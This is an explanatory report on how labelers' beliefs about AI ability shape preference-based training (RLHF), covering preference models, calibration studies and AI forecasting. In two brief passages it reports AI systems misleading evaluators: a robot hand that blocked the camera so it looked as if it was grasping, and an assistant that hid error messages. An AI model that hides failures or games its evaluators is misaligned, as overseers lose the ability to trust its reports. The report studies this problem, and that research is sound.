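# How labelers' beliefs about AI ability affect preference-based training

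## What does a labeler judge when comparing two behaviours?

In preference-based training, a person called the labeler compares two examples of an AI system's behaviour and picks the better one. The training process then adjusts the system to produce more of what labelers pick. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use on chatbots, simulated robots and game-playing programs. A labeler's choice may also depend on what the labeler believes the system can do, and that belief can be wrong.

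*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long road well away from it. A labeler watches one clip of the car driving safely on each road. If the trained car can repeat the cliff drive exactly and keep driving well afterwards, the short road is better, and a label for the long road makes the car needlessly slow. A less able car could go over the edge, because it may fail to reproduce the drive in the clip, or may reproduce it and then make a mistake after the point where the clip stops. The right label therefore depends on how well the car will drive after training, which neither clip shows.

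### How the training runs

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the system that most later work takes as its starting point. Three processes run side by side:

1. The system acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (a method of learning by trial and error) adjusts its behaviour to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
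2. Software cuts pairs of short clips out of the recorded runs and sends them to a labeler.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict reward in such a way that the clips labelers preferred come out with the higher totals.

The updated system then produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides this cycle into four phases: collecting behaviour, eliciting preferences, inferring the reward and training the system to maximize it.

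In the 2017 experiments, contractors compared clips lasting one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer. They could choose a clip, call a tie or click "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation. The reward model scores the rest of the robot's behaviour, so a mistaken assumption that runs through the labels can affect a great deal that no labeler watched.

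Labelers also have to keep making comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to rallies that went on indefinitely. Labelers therefore usually judge a system that is changing as they work. It begins by acting at random and may end up very good, so an opinion of its skill formed in the first hour can be badly out of date by the last.

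Some methods, such as *SP3O* (2026), leave out the reward model and fit the system's behaviour directly to the comparisons. For language models, the two behaviours are usually two answers to the same prompt. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that almost everyone trains on such pairs, reduced to one chosen and one rejected answer. The labeler's task is much the same in all these cases.

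### The vocabulary, on the road

Reinforcement learning has a few terms for what the car does and how well. The definitions below follow OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the car is, how fast it is going, and whether the road is wet. An *action* is what the system does in that state, such as braking or turning onto the cliff road. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose actions. It can involve chance, so at the fork the car might take the cliff road nine times in ten. The labeler sees a *segment*, which is a short stretch of states and actions, such as two seconds of the car rounding a bend. A *rollout* is a recorded run of the current policy, and software can cut segments from it.

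*Reward* is a number for how good a single step is. Suppose the car gets 10 points for arriving, loses 1 for every minute on the road, and loses 100 if it goes over the cliff. The *return* is the total reward over time. If the cliff road takes two minutes and the long road six, a safe trip has a return of 8 on the cliff road and 4 on the long one. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. At a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, the 10 points for arriving are worth 8.1 after two minutes and 5.3 after six. The calculations below don't use discounting.

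*Value* is the expected return from a given state if the system follows a given policy from there on, so it depends on how well the car drives. Suppose a fall counts as a flat loss of 100, and the trained car goes over the edge on one cliff drive in a hundred. Turning onto the cliff road is then worth 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 100, or 6.92, which is more than the 4 points for the long road. If the car goes over once in ten drives, the turn is worth −2.8. The two roads have equal value when the risk of a fall is about 3.7 per cent, or one in 27.

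The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state, given how the policy acts afterwards. Suppose a car picks its road at the fork by coin toss. If the cliff road's risk is one in a hundred, the fork has a value of 5.46 and the cliff road has an advantage of +1.46. If the risk is one in ten, the value is 0.6 and the advantage is −3.4. The car turns onto the cliff road in the same way in both cases, and only the driving afterwards differs. A label about the fork does not improve that driving.

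### From scores to preferences

Labels are choices and rewards are numbers, so the training needs a rule that connects them. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 point raises it to 73 per cent, 2 points to 88, and 4 points to 98. Christiano and colleagues compare this rule to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training applies the rule in reverse, and the algorithm finds the rewards that make the labelers' actual choices most probable. To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a labeler answers at random,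 since people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the comparison is. The predicted probability therefore never rises above 95 per cent.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 50 points to every score changes nothing. This is harmless because the best policy stays the same. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof that if labelers see everything and choose by this rule according to true returns, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every sequence up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. The condition that labelers judge by true returns is demanding.

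The 2017 system scores a clip by the total predicted reward inside it. If the clips follow both drives from the fork to the destination and are scored with the true rewards, the cliff road gets 8 and the other road gets 4, so the rule predicts that labelers choose the cliff road 98 times in 100. The calculation does not include the car's chance of falling on the next attempt. Dandekar and colleagues propose a belief-based preference model, which instead scores a clip by the advantage of its actions under the policy the labeler expects the system to follow.

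### Three judgements, and three ways to be wrong

A labeler who picks the wrong clip may have misjudged what the system did, whether the result was good, or what the system will be able to do. These mistakes have different causes and need different remedies.

Labelers can misjudge what the system did when they cannot see everything. In one OpenAI experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, which made evaluators think it was grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. Lang and colleagues analyse the general case, in which labelers see part of what happened and infer the rest from their beliefs. Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A labeler who takes a clean log as a sign of success will prefer the run with the hidden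 error, and training on such labels teaches the assistant to hide errors.

A labeler can also see everything and still misjudge whether the result was good. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the method works only as well as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like. This problem is common with written answers, where the labeler can read the whole text but may not know the subject. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

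The cliff road example is a problem of the remaining kind. The labeler can see both drives in full, correctly judge that both went well, and still choose the label that leads a clumsy car to drive off the cliff. The mistake is in the labeler's *capability belief*, the assumption about how well the system will act, both in the situation shown and afterwards. This belief is correct if it matches how the *post-training policy* will act. That is the policy the system has after training on the labels, so it doesn't exist yet when the labeler answers.

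Labelers can be asked to judge only the clip and leave the system's ability aside. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They also told those who labeled Atari games that it did not matter how the system had got into its situation. It is unclear how far people can follow such instructions. In the driving game Enduro, labelers tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the trained system did better than one that learned from the game's own score. This is consistent with labelers judging a clip partly by what they expected to happen next, though nobody asked them. In another driving study, Dandekar and colleagues instead told participants that their answers would be used to improve a self-driving car. They chose this wording so that people would think less about the clips themselves and more about how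 a learning car might behave. What a labeler judges therefore depends partly on the instructions. Lambert lists dependence on context and framing among the reasons why preferences fit poorly into a single fixed score.

This report is mainly about labelers' beliefs about what the system will be able to do. It discusses the other two judgements where the evidence overlaps, which it does a good deal. Lang and colleagues point out that a labeler who has to guess at unseen events could reason from a prior belief about the policy that produced them. Someone who thinks the assistant is competent will take a log that shows no errors to mean that the installation had none. Likewise, a reader who cannot check an answer has little to go on except how the answer sounds and how reliable the system usually seems.

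### Calibration and discrimination

There are two ways to measure how accurate such beliefs are, and the same labeler can do well on one and badly on the other. *Labeler calibration* is how closely labelers' capability beliefs match what the system can do. If a well-calibrated labeler gives the car a 70 per cent chance on each of many manoeuvres, the car should complete about 70 per cent of them. *Discrimination* is how well a labeler distinguishes the cases where the system succeeds from those where it fails, regardless of the labeler's average confidence.

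Suppose a car attempts ten overtakes and completes six. Before each attempt, Ana and Ben estimate its chance of success. Ana says 60 per cent every time. Ben says 90 per cent for each of the six that succeed and 70 per cent for each of the four that fail. Ana is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which overtakes are dangerous. Ben's estimates average 82 per cent, far above the true rate of 60 per cent, but he gives every success a higher chance than every failure.

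Steyvers and colleagues use a standard measure for each property. For calibration, they use expected calibration error. They group the forecasts by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Ana scores 0, which is perfect, and Ben scores 0.34. They measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Ben scores 1, which is perfect, and Ana scores 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

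Whether Ana or Ben gives better labels depends on what is at stake. If an overtake is worth attempting only when its chance of success is above 80 per cent, Ben approves the six good ones and rejects the four bad ones, while Ana rejects all ten. If the threshold is 65 per cent, Ben approves all ten, including the four bad ones. On the cliff road, the threshold was about 96 per cent with the numbers used earlier, and slight overconfidence is enough to reverse the label there.

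In writing about AI, "calibration" often refers instead to whether a model's confidence in its own answers matches how often it is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same distinction between calibration and discrimination for this kind of confidence. In its simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25 per cent error rate had to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers to bring the rate down to 5 per cent, because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. A model's confidence is also separate from a person's confidence in the model, so labelers could trust even a perfectly calibrated model far too much. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the gap with an invented case in which a model gives its answer a probability of 0.46 and a person who reads the model's explanation puts it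 at 0.95.

Labelers' confidence in their choices is also distinct from the accuracy of their beliefs about the AI. Participants in the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues rated how sure they were of each preference, but a person can be entirely sure of preferring the cliff road while being wrong about the car's abilities.

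## How accurately do people judge what AI systems can do?

Most of the evidence comes from people who use AI systems or forecast their progress, not from labelers. People are poor at telling which of a language model's answers are correct, and they tend to overestimate the model. Experts forecasting how good the best systems will soon be have more often underestimated them. A labeler's belief about a system's ability can contain both errors, because it combines an impression of the current system with a guess about how training will change it.

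### From one answer to the next

A labeler who has seen a few clips must guess how the system will act in situations the clips did not show. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied such guesses about language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a given question correctly, showed them an answer to a different question, and let them revise the estimate. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant worked through 15 pairs of questions, which produced 18,972 examples in total. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and covered subjects such as law, literature and mathematics, as well as puzzles meant to be hard for a model.

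When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. BERT predicted the changes fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81, so people evidently revise their estimates in consistent ways. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. BERT's average predicted chance of a revision was 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. In one pair, a right answer to a basic question about colour had little effect on what people expected for a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to change their estimate.

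This reasoning is sensible if a model that can do hard things can also do easy ones. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, often did not fit this pattern. It correctly worked out an economic quantity, which raised people's confidence that it could do basic arithmetic, but then got the arithmetic wrong. It kept track of players swapping positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical problem. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but could not pick out which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong.

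Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They used BERT to estimate what people would expect after seeing one answer. Their score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. An answer that a person gives a probability *b* of being right scores *b* if it is right and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, and the total is divided by the highest total possible. The weight α reflects how sure someone has to be before relying on the model, a threshold equal to α/(1 + α). Wrong answers count as much as right ones at a threshold of 50 per cent, and 99 times as much at 99 per cent.

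| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50 per cent threshold and worst at 99 per cent. An example from the paper shows how a better model can lead people into more errors. In it, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus assumes it can do all mathematics. If the three kinds of question come up equally often, a third of its answers are wrong.

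The measured reversal is much smaller than in this example. The best and worst scores at the 99 per cent threshold differ by only 0.013, and the researchers estimated them from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so some of the gap may be noise. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how confident people were in the wrong answers, and hardly at all on how many wrong answers there were. The scores imply that this confidence was a little over 60 per cent for both Alpaca and GPT-4. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, but people were no better at predicting them. That is a serious problem on the cliff road, where the label should change at a success rate of about 96 per cent.

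### Judging the answer on the screen

Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 participants, also from Prolific, 40 questions each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions.

With the models' ordinary explanations, participants told right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM 2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o mini, where guessing gives 0.5. The models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers, had much higher AUCs, between 0.75 and 0.78. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. It shows that the models' outputs contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but that this information was missing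 from the explanations. The researchers also found a calibration gap, which on the multiple-choice questions came mainly from people being too confident.

The size of the calibration gap depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, and on these GPT-3.5 answered 55 per cent correctly and PaLM 2 answered 50 per cent. Someone used to seeing these models do better would naturally have guessed too high. The poor discrimination is harder to explain this way, because AUC does not depend on the share of correct answers.

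In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, short ones were 24 to 34, and the briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at spotting mistakes (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). If labelers react the same way, the longer of two answers has an advantage unrelated to its accuracy.

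Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions.

Confident wording also affects people's trust. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 to include a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty in their answers, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Across languages, 15 per cent of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong, compared with 39 per cent for the larger Llama model and 49 per cent for the smaller one. Each Llama model was about as accurate when its wording was unsure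 as when it was confident.

The researchers then recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. They saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of each reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on confidently worded replies about 65 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 55 per cent in French to 79 per cent in Japanese. GPT-4o used more cautious phrases in Japanese than in English, but this did not protect readers, who were also more willing to rely on cautious phrases in Japanese.

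Whether relying on 65 per cent of confident answers is too much depends on the model. GPT-4o was wrong in 11 per cent of its confident answers in English, so relying on about two thirds of them is not reckless. The smaller Llama model was wrong in 70 per cent of its confident answers in Japanese. Participants could not tell which kind of model they were dealing with, because both can use the same phrases. The researchers estimated how often people would accept a wrong answer by multiplying the rate of reliance by the rate of confident errors. For GPT-4o, this gave 7 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Japanese. The estimates are rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions.

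The newest models in these three studies date from mid-2024, and none of the 2026 work discussed below repeats the experiments with later models. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which by itself would reduce overconfidence, but the remaining mistakes would not necessarily be easier to spot.

### Forecasts that were too low

People can also err in the other direction, by underestimating how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the institute's survey from November and December 2025, which included a question about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14 per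 cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

A reader's comment on the post points out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three. The experts' forecast for 2026, about two problems, was clearly too low, but on a test this small a difference of a few problems can look like four years of progress.

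A later survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gave a similar result. It asked experts to forecast the longest "time horizon" an AI model would reach by the end of 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For an 80 per cent success rate, the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours and close to the experts' median, with more than seven months of the year left.

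Not every group guessed too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. The table lists their results below the experts'.

| Measure | Who forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts | 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
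| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research), end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

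These forecasters were close on most of the tests, much too low on one and somewhat too high on another. Most had found the survey through an AI newsletter and its social media posts, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. They were therefore unusually ready to believe in fast progress, but they still forecast only about half of the companies' actual revenue. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their own forecasts had also erred in both directions, somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue.

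Expert knowledge may not help much. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers predictions that 169 people made in 2022. On the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Those questions also covered subjects such as energy and biological weapons, so this is only weak evidence about AI. The institute also found that both groups had underestimated how well AI would do on three older tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

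### How quickly a belief goes out of date

A correct judgement of what AI systems can do may be wrong a year later. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, in the organisation's original data, the time horizon at 50 per cent success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, growing a little more than threefold a year. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a summary of the new figures, gives a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year. At that rate, if someone correctly believed that the best model could manage one-hour tasks, the best model a year later could manage seven-hour ones. Another post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

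The individual measurements are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that the choice of tasks alone often makes a figure uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The tests include only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR estimated, rather than measured, the human time for most of the tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Even so, a sevenfold change in one year is larger than the usual uncertainty in a single figure.

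These figures compare the best models released at different times, whereas a labeler works on one model as it trains. The figures matter most for labelers whose idea of AI comes from a product they used some time ago, because they may judge a new model's behaviour as if it had an old model's abilities.

How capable a model appears also depends on the required success rate. The time horizon of Mythos was about 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and just over three hours at 80 per cent, so it is fair to say either that it can do a day's work or that it can do a morning's work. A labeler with only a general impression of the model's ability has no reason to choose the description that suits the task.

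### Why ability is hard to judge

People's abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can answer university physics questions can almost certainly do school arithmetic, so we can infer a lot about a person from a little evidence. Vafa and colleagues compare how people judge language models to how they judge one another's expertise, and their data fit that comparison. However, they asked only about language models, so people might have drawn different conclusions about a human who gave the same answers.

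AI systems have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people, which researchers call "jagged" ability. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) give an example in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They asked three leading models of late 2025, GPT-5.1 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to write a small web application for practising chess positions in which the player can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but often filled the board with impossible positions. The researchers point out that a beginner might have struggled with the code but would have checked that the application did its job. They suggest the models failed because training data record what people do but seldom the thinking behind it, such as checking one's own work, though this explanation has not been established. They also note that newer models may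 well have fixed this fault.

People are also likely to overestimate a model's ability on long tasks if they expect it to carry on after a good start as a person would. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time, but a labeler who watches ten steps will very probably see no mistake. Mineault and colleagues find that recent models do somewhat better on long tasks than this calculation predicts, but that their success rate still falls faster than people's as tasks get longer.

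*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyzes how an AI's uneven ability affects someone who cannot see where its weak spots are. In this mathematical model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers between them. The expected squared error of an estimate is the distance to the nearest known point on the left, times the distance to the nearest known point on the right, divided by the distance between those two points. It is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them.

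Gans pictures this as a bridge whose pillars are alternately 2 metres and 8 metres apart. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing it spends 80 per cent of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet an AI system's weak areas more often than they would expect from a simple average. If the builders double the number of pillars, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer everywhere, but the walker still spends 80 per cent of the time on the long spans. Similarly, a better AI system can make fewer errors and still be just as uneven.

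Suppose the walker will accept spans of up to 6 metres. A walker who can't see the pillars should stay off the bridge, but one who can see them can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Ana, who knew only the average success rate of the overtakes, is like the first walker, and Ben, who could tell the good overtakes from the bad, is like the second. Gans also shows that when tasks differ in many ways, users take a long time to learn where the weak areas are. His model helps explain why judging AI ability is difficult, but it describes an ideal user and contains no data on how badly real people do it.

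### Do the findings apply to labelers?

None of the studies described here measured what working labelers believe AI systems can do, so the evidence about labelers is indirect. It applies better to some parts of their job than to others.

Like many labelers, the participants in the experiments were paid by the task to judge material outside their own field. But they had very little experience with the systems they judged. Vafa and colleagues showed people one answer before asking about the next question, while a labeler may see hundreds of examples from the same system. That experience should help if the labeler finds out which answers were right, but it may help little if the labeler only marks one answer as better and never learns whether it was correct.

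The studies also test different parts of a belief about capability. Vafa and colleagues asked people to predict answers they had not seen, which is close to asking how the car will drive once the clip ends. Steyvers and colleagues asked whether an answer on the screen was right, which is mostly a question about the quality of the result. Forecasters predict the performance of systems that do not exist yet, as a labeler has to do with the post-training policy. But they predict the best score that any company's system will reach, which is weak evidence of what one car will be able to do after training on one set of labels. The experiments with individual answers all used text. A person watching a simulated robot can see it fall over, so they probably have less trouble telling success from failure.

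These studies therefore don't show whether labelers overestimate or underestimate AI ability on the whole. The same labeler can do both. Suppose she thinks the car currently goes over the edge once in 20 cliff drives, when the real figure is one in 10. She expects training to reduce this to one in 25, but it will actually fall to one in 100. She overestimates the current car and underestimates the trained one. Her label depends on her estimate for the trained car. At one in 25 the long road is better, so she chooses it, although the trained car would do better on the cliff road.

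Hiring more labelers may not solve the problem, because mistakes partly cancel out only if labelers make different ones. BERT, given just the two questions and whether the answer people saw was right, could predict when they would change their minds. This suggests that many people draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, though Vafa and colleagues studied people as a group and did not measure how much individuals differ. If labelers share the expectation that a system that can do hard things can also do easy ones, collecting more labels may repeat that mistake.

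## How does a belief about ability enter a preference?

A labeler's mistaken belief about a system does harm only if it changes the label. Researchers describe labeling with preference models, which are formulas for the probability that a labeler picks one segment over another. The models below all use the Bradley-Terry rule, in which this probability depends on the difference between the two segments' scores. They differ in what determines the score, and only some let it depend on the labeler's belief about the system's ability.

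The full rule first multiplies the difference between the scores by the inverse temperature, α, which expresses how reliably labelers choose the segment with the higher score. At α = 0 labelers choose at random, and as α grows they come closer to always choosing the higher-scoring one.

This example is invented, with a layout adapted from Dandekar and colleagues. A system can take a safe action, which ends the task with a reward of 0, or a risky action, which earns no immediate reward but leads to a state where its next action either wins (+1) or loses (−1). The labeler compares two one-step segments, one showing the safe action and the other the risky one. Neither shows what happens next. Future rewards are not discounted, and the rule doubles each lead before turning it into a probability (α = 2).

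### Counting only the rewards shown

The partial return model is the one Christiano and colleagues used, and most later work has kept it. The score is the sum of the rewards inside the segment:

score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L

Both segments in the example have a score of 0, so the probability of choosing the risky action is 1 / (1 + e⁰), or 50 per cent, whatever the labeler thinks of the system.

Under this model, labelers only have to see what happened and know how good it was. However, the model can give odd predictions. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) describe two segments of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash, while the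 second includes the penalty for the scrape. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would choose the second.

They also prove that labels based on partial return can fail to determine the best policy, no matter how many are collected. Suppose a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability, and refusing it gives 0. Gambling gains half a point on average, but if the prize were 9 points, it would lose half a point. In both cases, a labeler who always picks the higher partial return prefers winning to refusing and refusing to losing, so the labels can't show whether gambling is the better policy.

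Adding a constant to the reward for every step can cause a similar problem. A robot that loses a point for each step until it reaches its goal should hurry, while one that gains a point for each step should never reach it. For segments of equal length, partial return predicts the same labels for both robots.

### Comparing with the best possible behaviour

Knox and colleagues propose scoring a segment by how close its actions come to the best available. Let V\* be the value of a state if the system acts as well as possible from there on, and Q\* the value of taking a particular action and then acting as well as possible. The score is the sum of the advantages under this ideal policy:

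score = A\*(s₁, a₁) + … + A\*(s_L, a_L), where A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

The best action in a state has an advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative advantage. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so labelers tend to choose the segment with less regret.

In the example, an ideal system always wins after the risky action, so Q\* is 1 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one. V\* at the start is the larger of these values, 1. The advantages are therefore 0 and −1, so the risky action leads by 1 point. The model predicts that labelers choose it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88 per cent of the time.

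Labelers can follow this model only if they recognise the best behaviour, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely where people have little expertise. Labelers must also judge the decision and ignore luck. For example, they must count buying a lottery ticket as a mistake even when the ticket wins.

Dandekar and colleagues object that a system's training data, learning method or hardware may keep it from ever behaving ideally. In the example, a system that loses more often than it wins should take the safe action, but most labels would favour the risky one.

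### Expecting an imperfect system

The belief-based preference model keeps the same calculation but replaces the ideal policy with the policy the labeler expects the system to have after training:

score = A^belief(s₁, a₁) + … + A^belief(s_L, a_L)

Suppose the labeler expects the system to win 90 per cent of the time after the risky action. That action is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8, and the safe action is worth 0. We get each action's advantage by subtracting the value of the starting state, which cancels out when we compare the two. The risky action therefore leads by 0.8 points, and the probability of choosing it is 1 / (1 + e^−1.6), or 83 per cent. A labeler who expects the system to win 40 per cent of the time values the risky action at 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, and the probability of choosing it falls to 1 / (1 + e^0.4), or 40 per cent.

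Both labelers want the same thing, since a win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth −1 to each. They differ only in what they think the system can do, and this difference turns a large majority for the risky action into a majority against it. A labeler who expects the system to win every time gives the same 88 per cent as the regret model, so the regret model is the special case in which labelers expect perfection.

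Under this model, labelers must have some expectation about the system, but it need not be correct. The formula doesn't specify where the expectation comes from. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that people might base it on how they perceive the system's current behaviour, on experience with similar systems, or on an estimate of how good such systems can get.

This flexibility makes the model hard to test from labels alone. Suppose a labeler expects the system to win 90 per cent of the time but values a loss at −11 points. The risky action is then worth 0.9 − 1.1, which is also −0.2, and the predicted probability is again 40 per cent. The label alone is not enough to tell whether the labeler has low confidence in the system or considers a loss very bad. To separate the two explanations, researchers must either change people's beliefs and see whether their labels change, as Dandekar and colleagues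 did in their driving study, or use an algorithm that infers beliefs and goals separately.

### Extending what the labeler is watching

*SP3O*, the method that trains a system without a reward model, comes with a preference model in which labelers add up the rewards they see and then estimate how the current policy will carry on:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−2)r_(L−1) + γ^(L−1) × Q̂(s_L, a_L)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Q̂ is the labeler's estimate of the value of the last action shown, assuming the system follows its current policy afterward. The estimate may be wrong by up to a fixed amount in either direction.

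The segments in the example have only one step, so the score is just the estimate. If the system currently wins 40 per cent of the time and the labeler knows this, the risky action scores −0.2 and the labeler has a 40 per cent probability of choosing it. How much the labeler expects training to help makes no difference. If the labeler overestimates the risky action by 0.3 points, its score rises to 0.1 and the probability to 55 per cent, so a fairly small error reverses the majority preference.

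The argument for this model is that people can learn how a policy behaves by watching it, without knowing the best possible behaviour. That seems reasonable for a simulated robot that keeps falling over. It is more doubtful for language models, because Vafa and colleagues found that people who see one answer draw poor conclusions about others.

Longer segments reduce the effect of a bad estimate because discounting gives it less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate keeps 96 per cent of its full weight in a 5-step segment and 61 per cent in a 50-step segment. But labelers can make fewer comparisons in the same viewing time when segments are longer. In simulations with a running robot, the best segment length increased with the total number of steps available for comparison.

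No people took part in these experiments. Software generated the robot labels from the true rewards, and it used the reward the robot went on to collect in place of a labeler's estimate. The results therefore show how well the method works if labelers judge this way, but provide no evidence that they do.

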